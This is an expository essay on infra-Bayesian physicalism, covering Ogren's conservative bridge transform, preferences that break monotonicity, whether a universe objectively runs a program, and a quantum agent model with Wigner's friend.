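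Under each hypothesis, the AI uses the bridge transform to find the programs that the universe runs, then looks for agents among them. In the original version, a program's score as an agent is its physicalist intelligence, measured against a candidate goal, minus the bits needed to describe that goal. For example, a program with an intelligence of 40 bits relative to a 10-bit goal scores 30 bits. A table does extremely well at the goal of being exactly that table, but describing the goal takes about as many bits as the table's intelligence relative to it, so the table scores roughly zero.

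The AI then has to decide which agent is its user. PreDCA looks for precursors, agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* instead describes a setup in which the AI starts up in a room with the user, who reads its output on a screen while a camera shows it what the user does. No other agent has such a short loop of cause and effect with the AI at that time. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. In each remaining hypothesis, it infers the goal of that hypothesis's user, and it then chooses the policy that best achieves these goals on average across the hypotheses. The AI considers only the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it has no incentive to change what the user wants.

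The whole proposal is informal, and the monotonicity principle complicates the step in which the AI infers the user's goal. If the AI models the user as a physicalist agent with a monotone loss, it can't directly represent someone who would rather die than live in agony. It might explain that person's choices by attributing a belief in an afterlife to them, as in the third response of 2021, and then plan using values the person doesn't have. In 2023 Kosoy wrote that modeling users this way would require explaining why the principle could apply to the values people would reach after full reflection, and that every explanation she could imagine meant accepting something implausible. The alternative was to model the user as a Cartesian agent and build the AI to reason from the user's point of view. She has since added a note that the explanation no longer seems necessary, because the monotonicity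 problem is apparently solved.

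## Can the framework do without monotonicity?

In a short online note, Kosoy sketched a repair that removes the monotonicity principle by changing the bridge transform while keeping the worst-case rule. Marcus Ogren developed this repair in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, and credits Kosoy with all the mathematics. Ogren calls the 2021 operation the liberal bridge transform and its replacement the conservative bridge transform. Kosoy's intuition for the conservative transform is that a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

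### What an agent may believe about computations

The repair begins by redefining a hypothesis. In the 2021 framework, a hypothesis described program outputs and physical states, and the agent derived its beliefs about manifest facts from that description. A computationalist hypothesis is itself a belief about program outputs and manifest facts. Formally, it is an ultracontribution Θ on pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions.

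1. Θ gives weight only to pairs in which y is in α.
2. For every map s from Γ to Γ, the following steps turn each member of Θ into another member of Θ. Change y to s(y) in every pair and leave α as it is. Then delete the weight on any pair whose new y falls outside its α.

In symbols, the second condition is

χ_{el Γ} (s × id)_* Θ ⊆ Θ for every s : Γ → Γ.

If physics leaves open that the outputs are y′, the agent must treat y′ as possibly correct. So the agent can't be sure of a program's output unless the universe runs the program. Ogren's example is that an agent can't know that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something computes it, such as a calculator, a person, or 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

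For a single program that prints 0 or 1, the old and new rules compare as follows.

| Belief | Allowed in 2021? | Allowed now? |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs and prints 0 | Yes | Yes |
| The program may or may not run, output unknown | Yes | Yes |
| The program does not run, output unknown | No | Yes |
| The program does not run, and it prints 0 | No | No |
| The program does not run, and each output has probability exactly one half | No | No |

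Only the third row changes. The last belief fails because the map that sends both outputs to 1 would put all the weight on (1, {0, 1}), and the belief allows only half the weight there. An agent that is sure a program doesn't run must therefore have complete Knightian uncertainty about what the program would print.

The second condition also links programs. Suppose a machine runs program Q exactly when program P prints 1, and P can print only 0 or 1. If physics left P's output open, the agent could change that output without changing α. Whether Q runs would then stay the same, which contradicts how the machine works. So the universe must run P, by Ogren's Proposition 4. If P had more than two possible outputs, physics might fix only whether P prints 1, and the universe would then run P in part. Similarly, if an agent is certain that two programs print the same digit of pi, the universe runs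 both or neither.

Ogren also proves that intersections, convex hulls and finite weighted mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are themselves computationalist. An agent can therefore average its hypotheses using prior weights, and the result still meets both conditions. He considers these properties weak evidence that the definition is natural, which seems right, since many less useful definitions would have them too.

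### Building the conservative bridge transform

The agent still needs to derive beliefs about computations from physics. The conservative bridge transform, CBr(Θ), starts from a physicalist hypothesis Θ on outputs and physical states, applies the liberal transform to get Br(Θ), and then takes four more steps.

1. Keep only the maximal members of Br(Θ). A member is maximal if nobody could move any of its weight to a larger α, or add weight, without leaving Br(Θ). In these members the universe computes as little as the hypothesis allows.
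2. Apply every map s to the outputs of these members, with the usual deletions, and collect the results. The map that changes nothing keeps the original members in the collection.
3. Add all weighted averages and limits, which gives the closed convex hull.
4. Add every contribution that puts the same weight or less on each triple.

The last step discards weight but never moves it to a smaller α. The liberal transform allows both, and moving weight to a smaller α keeps open the possibility that more programs run.

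The second step makes no difference for the simple lamps, but it matters for some hypotheses. Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2, and the agent has no idea which. A lamp is off if the output is 0. If the output is 1, the lamp is off half the time and red otherwise. If the output is 2, it is off half the time and green otherwise. One maximal member of the liberal transform has weight 0.5 on (0, {0, 1}, off) and 0.5 on (0, {0, 2}, off). Neither set can be enlarged to {0, 1, 2}, because at most half the weight can be on triples with the lamp off and 1 in α, and the same limit applies to 2. If a map changes the output to 1, the second triple disappears and the first becomes (1, {0, 1}, off). Its α can now be enlarged, so what remains is not maximal, and no maximal member contains it. Without the second step, the result would exclude what remains and violate the second condition on hypotheses.

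Consider again the agent whose loss is 5 if the universe runs a certain program and 3 if it doesn't.

| Case | Does the program run? Liberal | Does the program run? Conservative | Liberal loss | Conservative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lamp shows the output | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| B: lamp unplugged, output unknown | Perhaps | No | 5 | 3 |
| C: lamp unplugged, output known to be 0 | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |

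In case B, only α = {0, 1} remains after the first step, so the program doesn't run. The agent now prefers case B to case A, and it will pull the plug if the effort adds less than 2 units of loss.

An agent with a monotone loss evaluates every policy as before. Its worst case is always among the maximal members, in which as little as possible runs, and both transforms include the maximal members. The fair counterfactual doesn't change this, because a larger α makes fewer histories real and so constrains the policy less. The 2021 results about agreement with Cartesian agents therefore still hold for the original selfish loss.

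### What Ogren proves about it

Proposition 2 states that if the agent applies the conservative transform and forgets the physical states, it gets a computationalist hypothesis. The second step of the construction ensures this for the maximal members, and Ogren checks that averaging, taking limits and discarding weight preserve the property.

Proposition 3 is a new version of idempotence. If the agent uses the manifest facts α as the physical state and applies the conservative transform to a computationalist hypothesis, it gets exactly the same hypothesis back. With the liberal transform, the second set of manifest facts could also be smaller than the first. Ogren shows that the two sets are equal in every maximal member, and the conservative transform starts from those members.

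It follows immediately (Corollary 1) that every computationalist hypothesis is the conservative transform of some belief about outputs and physical states, because the manifest facts can serve as the physical states. The conservative transform can therefore produce every belief the new definition allows, including the belief that the universe doesn't run a particular program.

Kosoy points out that physicists' theories still translate into the framework in much the same way. One writes the theory as a joint belief about outputs and physical states, then applies the transform. But the existing treatment of quantum theory doesn't carry over automatically. Ogren notes that several proofs in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* use monotonicity, and he suggests redoing the analysis as a possible project.

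### Preferences that become possible

An agent can now prefer nonexistence to torture, or object to a separate world full of misery. A selfish agent can also weigh several copies of itself in more ways. Kosoy and Appel's loss counted only the best-off copy. Averaging over copies would have broken the monotonicity principle, because adding a copy with a loss of 0.9 to one with a loss of 0.1 raises the average to 0.5.

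The choice of rule matters in the earlier problem, where a predictor may fine the real robot if a simulated one accepts a prize. Combining the losses from that problem in three ways gives these results.

| Whose loss counts | Accept | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 0.10 | 0.45 | Accept |
| Average over copies | 0.325 | 0.475 | Accept |
| Worst-off copy | 0.55 | 0.50 | Decline |

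The calculation can now include the heavy fine. But the framework doesn't specify which rule a selfish agent should use, and an agent that averages still accepts. Identical copies still count only once under every rule.

The repair matters for an AI that simulates people in the course of its reasoning, because it might harm them. Some writers call this harm "mindcrime". As Ogren explains, a physicalist agent doesn't care whether a computation runs in a human brain, in a supercomputer or in its own mind. If it dislikes a computation, it has a reason not to run it even as a thought experiment.

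The agent can still reason roughly about a program's result. Suppose a program simulates a person and prints how much they suffer, from 1 to 3. A rule of thumb might exclude 1 without a detailed simulation. The set α then contains universes with outputs 2 and 3, so physics narrows the answer to 2 or 3 without running the whole program. With a monotone loss, disliking the program could never be an agent's reason for wanting to stop there.

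Ogren warns that this caution could interfere with learning, since an agent that avoids simulating things can't experiment freely. He suggests that, to learn, the agent might have to ignore mindcrime on a single trusted computer, but then anyone it simulated there would lose the protection.

### Less uncertainty, higher loss

Under the liberal transform, narrowing a belief never adds possibilities to the result. Kosoy and Appel valued this property, but the conservative transform lacks it. Ogren gives a counterexample with two computational universes and one physical state, which has the same form as cases B and C. The belief in case C is narrower than in case B because the agent has ruled out one output. But the result in case C is that the program runs, which the result in case B excluded.

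How much the agent expects to lose with an unplugged lamp now depends on how precisely it can guess the digit.

| Belief about the chance that the digit is 1 | Liberal loss | Conservative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exactly 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, the program can go unrun with a weight of at most 0.3, so the loss is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4. The lamp is the same in every row. An agent with exact probabilities gains nothing from the repair, just as it could gain nothing from the liberal transform.

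Part of this behavior is defensible. If the robot works out the digit on its own processor, the universe has run the program. A robot that dislikes the program should then expect a loss of 5 and avoid the calculation. On this reading, the robot has changed the world as well as learned something about case B, and a complete description of the physical state would include its processor.

That defense doesn't cover ignorance about physics. Suppose the agent doesn't know how a lamp is wired, and its hypothesis allows either output with either lamp state. This belief includes Case A as a possibility. The liberal transform leaves open whether the program runs. Under the conservative transform, the program certainly doesn't run, because nothing in the belief requires it to run. Ogren observes that the conservative transform likewise turns the belief that allows everything into a confident claim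 that computations and physics have no connection.

An agent that uses sets of possibilities should be able to leave part of the world unspecified and still rely on its worst-case estimate. Here it expects a loss of 3, although it would expect a loss of 5 if it considered one of those possibilities alone.

The error could also affect what the agent does. Suppose the agent can keep a computer that is running the disliked program, or give it to a stranger it has no beliefs about. It expects a loss of 5 if it keeps the computer and 3 if it doesn't, so it gives the computer away. If the program were a person in pain, the agent would expect less suffering from handing that person over because it doesn't know what the stranger will do.

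The agent could avoid this by splitting the belief into separate hypotheses. If it gives equal weight to the stranger running the program and not running it, the expected loss is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4. This works when the agent can list the relevant possibilities, but sets were meant to help when it can't.

More detailed physics causes the same difficulty, as in the earlier example of a chip hidden in the lamp's base.

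### What this means for learning

A similar repair from 2021 kept only the maximal points and their mixtures. It had the same fault, which Kosoy and Appel expected to damage learning. The 2025 version adds the changes of output and defines the resulting beliefs, but refinement still fails.

No one has shown whether the conservative transform harms learning. The 2021 warning will remain a conjecture until researchers prove regret bounds for physicalist agents.

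Kosoy thinks the new framework is more natural than the old one, but she still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one is not running, and this limits the guarantees we can expect.

Suppose the base of the unplugged lamp is sealed and may contain a chip that runs the disliked program. Nothing the agent can observe depends on whether the chip is there. The agent can crush the base, which destroys any chip but adds a loss of 0.5.

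| Hypothesis | Loss if it leaves the base alone | Loss if it crushes the base |
|---|---|---|
| No chip | 3 | 3.5 |
| Chip | 5 | 3.5 |

Under the liberal transform, the agent would never crush the base, because the program might still be running somewhere else. Under the conservative transform, it crushes the base if it gives the chip a weight above one quarter. No observation will ever change that weight. If the agent guesses wrong, it loses 0.5 or 1.5 more than if it had known the truth. So no learning theorem can guarantee that such an agent will eventually do well whichever hypothesis is true.

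The repair lets an agent act on the belief that a program isn't running, but only the prior can support that belief. This seems acceptable for ordinary judgments, since people also rely on simplicity when they assume that rocks don't contain suffering minds. But it also means that two agents with the same values and evidence could disagree permanently about how much suffering there is.

Kosoy's later proposal, in which the agent learns mathematics and keeps a fixed prior about physics, fits this limit. This agent doesn't have to learn from observation which programs are absent. Its loss can be any [0, 1]-valued function of the manifest facts and training time, so it doesn't have to be monotone. Kosoy also requires the agent's beliefs about mathematics and physics to form a coherent hypothesis. If physics could leave y′ open when the actual outputs are y, the same physical possibility must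 also be available when the actual outputs are y′.

### Choosing between the transforms

Ogren proposes looking for a list of axioms that only one bridge transform satisfies. A theorem proving such a list might confirm one of the existing definitions or lead to a better one. It would also let people debate the axioms instead of the two transforms' definitions, which are so technical that few readers could judge them directly. Readers can judge, for example, whether learning a digit should ever add possibilities.

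The lamp already shows that no list can contain everything one might want. Consider four properties:

- Forgetting the manifest facts gives back the original belief about outputs and physical states.
- The agent can't be sure of a program's output unless the universe runs the program.
- Narrowing a belief never adds possibilities to the result.
- In case B, the program certainly doesn't run.

No transform has all four properties. If the program certainly doesn't run in case B, then α is always {0, 1} there. The belief in case C is narrower, so α must be {0, 1} there too. The agent in case C knows that the output is 0, so it gives weight to (0, {0, 1}, off). But if the agent can't be sure of an output that nothing computes, it must also allow (1, {0, 1}, off). Forgetting α turns this into (1, off), which case C excludes.

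The liberal transform lacks the last property, and the conservative transform lacks the third. A transform without the second would let an agent know a digit of pi while believing that nothing computes it. Many people would find that natural, because they think mathematical facts are true whether or not anyone works them out. But the framework would then need another way to determine when a universe runs a program, since both transforms rely on varying the outputs that physics leaves open.

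A requirement about learning could help choose among these options. Kosoy has explored a similar question about the worst-case rule, the other source of monotonicity, by asking which decision rules would let an agent learn certain natural classes of hypotheses. By her account, the worst-case rule allows this learning. So do rules under which the agent can assume that nature cooperates, along with one further family, but adding two worst-case evaluations with different rewards fails in general. She hasn't written out all the proofs, and she doesn't know whether any other rules allow it. If none do, that would be a new argument for judging by the worst case. A comparable theorem about bridge transforms would directly test the 2021 prediction that a repair of this kind harms learning.

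## Is it an objective matter which computations a universe runs?

Both versions of the bridge transform start from an agent's beliefs, so two agents with different beliefs can disagree about which computations the same lamp runs. Kosoy and Appel themselves raise this as an objection, since the theory is supposed to give no observer a special place. If a hypothesis gives weight only to computational universes in some set F, then by Proposition 2.7 every α that the transform produces lies inside F. Any fact about programs built into the hypothesis therefore counts as fixed by physics, and what a universe "runs" seems to depend on what the agent knows.

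### Two agents and one lamp

Proposition 2.14 describes exactly what a new piece of mathematical knowledge changes. An agent that learns F and then applies the transform gets the same result as one that applies the transform first, then discards every computational universe outside F and cuts each α down to its members in F.

Suppose two programs, P and Q, each print 0 or 1, and a lamp is on exactly when their outputs match. The lamp is on. Anna knows neither output, so for her α can be {00, 11}. In that case the outputs must match, but the universe needn't run either program. Ben has worked out that P prints 0. His F is {00, 01}, which cuts {00, 11} down to {00}, so he concludes that the universe runs both programs. He and Anna therefore disagree about whether it runs Q, as well as P, even though neither of them has run Q.

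Kosoy and Appel reply that learning a fact is a physical event. Ben is part of the universe, so once he has learned what P prints, the universe contains a memory that depends on P. Anna can include this memory in her hypothesis, along with the lamp, without knowing the digit. A memory of 0 is then compatible only with 00, and a memory of 1 only with 11, so α has a single member in either case. Anna still can't tell what the programs print, but she now agrees with Ben that the universe runs both.

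The reply works here because Ben's memory is reliable and Anna knows about it. If she thinks he records the wrong digit a tenth of the time, his memory is like the noisy lamp, and the greatest probability that the universe doesn't run P is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Ben is certain of his answer and puts that probability at 0. If he has made a mistake and P prints 1, he treats a falsehood as a fact fixed by physics, and Anna has no reason to follow him.

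The agents also need to agree on which programs to consider. Suppose Anna leaves Q out. The lamp then gives her no information about P, and the universe might not run P. If she instead treats Q's output as one more physical fact, that fact and the lamp together reveal what P prints, so the universe must run P. By Proposition 2.16, ignoring a program never gives a more informative answer than including it, whether as physics or as mathematics. By Proposition 2.15, adding a program changes nothing if the agent can already work out its output from those of the others on its list.

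Kosoy and Appel conclude only that there is "possibly" a sense in which manifest facts are objective. They suggest looking for agreement theorems for physicalist agents, but list this among the problems they don't clearly know how to approach. Kosoy's conjectured version of Aumann's theorem would be one such result. Agreement may be harder to get with the conservative transform, because its verdict on the unplugged lamp changes from "no" to "yes" when an agent learns the digit, whereas the 2021 verdicts, "perhaps" and "yes", are compatible.

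### Sharing a loss function

A person and a physicalist AI with the same loss function can still prefer different outcomes if they disagree about which computations the universe runs, because the loss depends on α, which represents those computations.

Suppose a person wants the universe to run a certain simulation, with a loss of 0.2 if it does and 0.9 if it doesn't. The AI has the same loss function, but it has used a shortcut to learn what the simulation would print. For the AI, every α now contains only that output, so the loss is 0.2 whatever it does next, and it has no reason to start the simulation the person is still waiting for. Kosoy and Appel's reply implies that the person should accept that the universe has run the simulation, since the AI's memory now depends on its output. Someone who wanted the simulated events to happen would probably not accept this.

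An agreement theorem might protect the AI from simulators, but it would not settle whether the person in the example got what they wanted.

### Does every rock run every program?

Philosophers have long disputed whether running a program is an objective property at all. Hilary Putnam (1988), in *Representation and Reality*, argued that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, a simple program that moves among a fixed number of states. Suppose a rock passes through physical states r1, r2, r3 and r4 in four minutes, and the program should go through states A, B, A and B. If "A" means "r1 or r3" and "B" means "r2 or r4", the rock has done what the program requires. John Searle (1992), in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, argued similarly that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him would match the structure of the word processor WordStar. If they are right, a physicalist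 agent has nothing to work for, because every universe already runs every program.

David Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that an object runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right states from a different starting state. Putnam's labels cover only the four states the rock passed through, so they don't show that the rock meets this requirement. Chalmers found the requirement still too weak for programs without input, because an object with little more than a clock and a dial can meet it. He therefore also required separate parts of the object to correspond to separate parts of the program's state.

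Kosoy and Appel do not discuss this debate, so the comparison here is an outside interpretation of their definition. The bridge transform shares the central idea of Chalmers's reply, which is that the physical state must vary with the program's output as well as match the actual output. The rock, like the unplugged lamp, would have been the same whatever the program printed, so α can contain both outputs.

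But Chalmers considers other states that the object could physically have been in, while the transform considers other outputs of the same program on the same input, all but one of which are mathematically impossible. The transform also takes the dependence from the agent's hypothesis, whereas Chalmers looks for it in the object's causal structure. Someone could therefore restate Putnam's labels as a hypothesis that the rock's state depends on the program's output, and the definition would not rule it out. A simplicity prior would give this hypothesis little weight, because an arbitrary pairing of outputs with rock states takes many bits to write down. For 1,000 programs that each print 0 or 1, just choosing between two pairings for each program takes 1,000 bits.

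This answers Putnam only in part. The 2021 transform denies that the rock must run the program, but it never rules out that the rock does. When the agent already knows a program's output, as with 2 + 2, Putnam's conclusion holds and every universe runs the program.

The definition also lacks Chalmers's requirement about parts. A computational universe records only what programs output, not the steps that produce it, so a table of stored answers counts as running them. This is why a shortcut was enough for the AI. The person could require the intermediate steps by listing them as separate programs, as Kosoy and Appel do for gliders, but would then have to decide which steps matter, which physics doesn't determine.

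### A quantum agent with a memory tape

Quantum mechanics is a hard test for any account of which computations a universe runs, because its interpretations differ on how many copies of an observer there are. In the Copenhagen interpretation, each observation collapses the quantum state to a single result. The Born rule gives the probability of each result as the squared length of the matching part of the state. In the many-worlds interpretation, the state never collapses, and every result occurs on its own branch.

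In a review of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy criticizes both the Copenhagen and many-worlds interpretations. Copenhagen gives probabilities only for observations, so an agent that cares about unobserved things can't compute an expected loss. Many-worlds describes the whole universe, but in her view it has no rule of its own for the probability of an observation. She also rejects the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, which adds a definite trajectory to the quantum state, because it makes observations depend only on positions and conflicts with relativity.

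The agent in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step, one operation writes the observation and the action the policy prescribes for it on the tape, and a second operation then changes the environment according to that action. Both operations are unitary, so they are reversible and involve no collapse. The model allows only deterministic policies, so an agent can act randomly only by using a quantum coin in its environment.

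Under the hypothesis Θ, the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. For each policy, the Born rule gives the probabilities for every possible measurement on the agent and environment together, at any time. Θ leaves the correlations between different measurements unspecified, because quantum mechanics has no joint probabilities for incompatible measurements. A physical state is a list of results for all the measurements. The universe runs a copy of the agent that sees green if the physical state determines what the policy does after green. Since there are infinitely many measurements, the paper applies the bridge transform to every finite set of them and keeps only the beliefs allowed by all these sets.

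### One qubit, two copies

In the smallest interesting case, the environment is a qubit that is equally likely to show red or green, and the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Its policy is to choose 0 whatever it sees. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability that the agent doesn't see green is 1/2. If the physical state includes only a reading of the memory tape, the maximum probability that the universe runs no copy of the agent that sees green is also 1/2.

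The paper then adds a measurement on the qubit and the memory together, chosen to distinguish this policy from policies that respond to green with 1.

| Result of the added measurement | Always 0 | 0 on red, 1 on green | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

As with the noisy lamp, the limit is the overlap between the columns, which is now 1/3. A better measurement lowers the overlap further. The first two policies leave the universe in quantum states whose inner product is 1/2, and the best measurement for telling them apart gives a total variation distance of √(1 − 1/4), or about 0.87. The probability that the universe doesn't run the copy that sees green is therefore at most about 0.13. By symmetry, the same bound holds for the copy that sees red, so the probability that at least one copy is missing is at most 0.27.

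The universe therefore usually runs both copies, so the paper calls the result a form of many-worlds. Two natural conjectures fail: that the transform would reproduce the Copenhagen probabilities exactly, and that only one copy would exist. The paper suggests that both might hold in the limit of very many actions, but doesn't prove this.

### Where the Copenhagen probabilities come back

Theorem 4.19 recovers a looser agreement, for agents with at least two actions. Let p be the Copenhagen probability of some set of histories, and let u be the greatest probability that the universe doesn't run the agent on any of them. Following the proof through gives

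1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ u ≤ 1 − p.

The upper limit on u comes from reading the memory tape, and the lower limit comes from how well any measurement can distinguish two quantum states. When p is 0.01, u lies between 0.86 and 0.99, and when p is 0.99, u is at most 0.01. For the qubit, p is 1/2 and u equals the lower limit.

Suppose the agent measures a thousand fresh qubits and the set contains every record with at least 900 greens. The set's Copenhagen probability is tiny, so u is almost 1 and the universe need not run any copy with such a record. It almost certainly must run a copy with a more typical record. Kosoy makes a stronger claim, writing that only some branches exist and that every copy's statistical tests will eventually confirm the Copenhagen probabilities, provided that the branches no longer interfere with each other. The 2021 transform can never rule a copy out, so it doesn't support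 the claim that some branches are absent. The improbable copies may exist, but they can't increase a monotone loss.

In the Copenhagen interpretation, the probabilities of all the ways a history could continue add up to the probability of the history so far. But in the physicalist model, the universe may have to run the agent on the first part of a history with a higher probability than on all of its continuations taken together. The paper compares this to branches disappearing and leaves it for further study.

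### What the quantum agent chooses

Suppose red has a loss of 0 and green a loss of 1. The Copenhagen expected loss is 0.5. For the selfish physicalist agent, the best-off copy determines the loss, so the agent has a loss only when there is no red copy, and its expected loss is about 0.13. If the qubit keeps the same color forever, this difference recurs at every step and never averages out.

The difference averages out under the conditions of Theorem 4.26. Each observation must correspond to a single state of the environment, and the agent must have some chance of getting from any observation to any other, so that no early result traps it. As the number of steps grows, the lowest average loss the agent can achieve is then the same under both interpretations, and a policy that is nearly optimal for one is nearly optimal for the other. When an early result traps the agent, the losses can differ,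 but the paper argues that the best policies still agree in the long run.

The interpretations can recommend different actions when someone measures an observer. In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, a friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle that is equally likely to be up or down, then chooses action 0 or 1. Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend's memory. His measurement shows which action the friend chose and whether the "up" and "down" parts of the laboratory's state combine with a plus or a minus sign.

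If the friend always chooses action 0 and no collapse has occurred, Wigner is certain to find a plus. If the friend's observation caused a collapse, Wigner is equally likely to find a plus or a minus. For illustration, suppose the loss is 0 for action 0 with a plus, 1 for action 0 with a minus, and 0.3 for action 1 with either sign.

| Friend's policy | Expected loss with collapse | Expected loss without collapse |
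|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A friend who believes in collapse chooses 1, but the physicalist friend chooses 0, because the universe is certain to run the computation in which Wigner finds a plus.

A commenter on *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* objects that the thought experiment doesn't show an inconsistency in the Copenhagen interpretation, because Wigner and his friend disagree about when the collapse occurred but their measurements never conflict. That seems right if the theory only has to account for records. But the objection doesn't help the friend, who has to choose an action before Wigner measures anything and needs to know which column of the table to use.

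### Objections to the quantum result

Another commenter asked whether any mathematically precise interpretation could be given an infra-Bayesian form. According to the reply under *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an agent could take a set of possible worlds and either judge them by the worst case or weight them by the Born rule. The first method ignores the quantum probabilities. The second makes the expected loss depend on which set of worlds the agent chose, and it needs a loss function already defined on those worlds. A loss defined on computations is meant to avoid this dependence. But the physicalist model also involves a choice, which is to leave the correlations between measurements completely open. Kosoy calls this natural, and it is hard to think of a less arbitrary option, but a hypothesis with definite correlations could lead to different manifest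 facts.

Someone else wondered how probabilities for measurement results could capture interference. Bell's theorem rules out a large class of such models, but Kosoy answered that it applies only to local theories with ordinary probabilities and a single outcome. Her framework uses sets of contributions and allows several copies, so the theorem doesn't cover it. She doesn't know whether the framework is local.

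The toy model is also less physicalist than the theory it is meant to test. It separates the agent from its environment at the start, lists only the programs that make up the agent's policy, and postulates that the universe evolves according to that policy. A realistic version would begin with a description of physics that doesn't mention the agent, and its list might include a program that checks one digit of a quantity in quantum field theory. The universe's dependence on the policy would then have to follow from a "theory of origin" explaining how physics produced the agent, and nobody has formalized one. So the quantum results support the transform's treatment of copies, given a link between program and physics. They give no independent evidence about how to establish that link, which is also the point in dispute over the rock.

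Kosoy and Ogren both think someone should recheck the results for the 2025 framework. The proofs of the upper limits on u and on the loss rely on functions that never decrease as α grows. Since both transforms give the same worst case for such functions, the limits on u should still hold for any one finite set of measurements. Combining the sets is harder because the original definition relies on the fact that adding measurements can only narrow the agent's beliefs, and the conservative transform doesn't guarantee this. The theorems about choice also assume that the best-off copy determines the loss, so they don't cover an agent that averages over its copies or cares most about the worst-off one.
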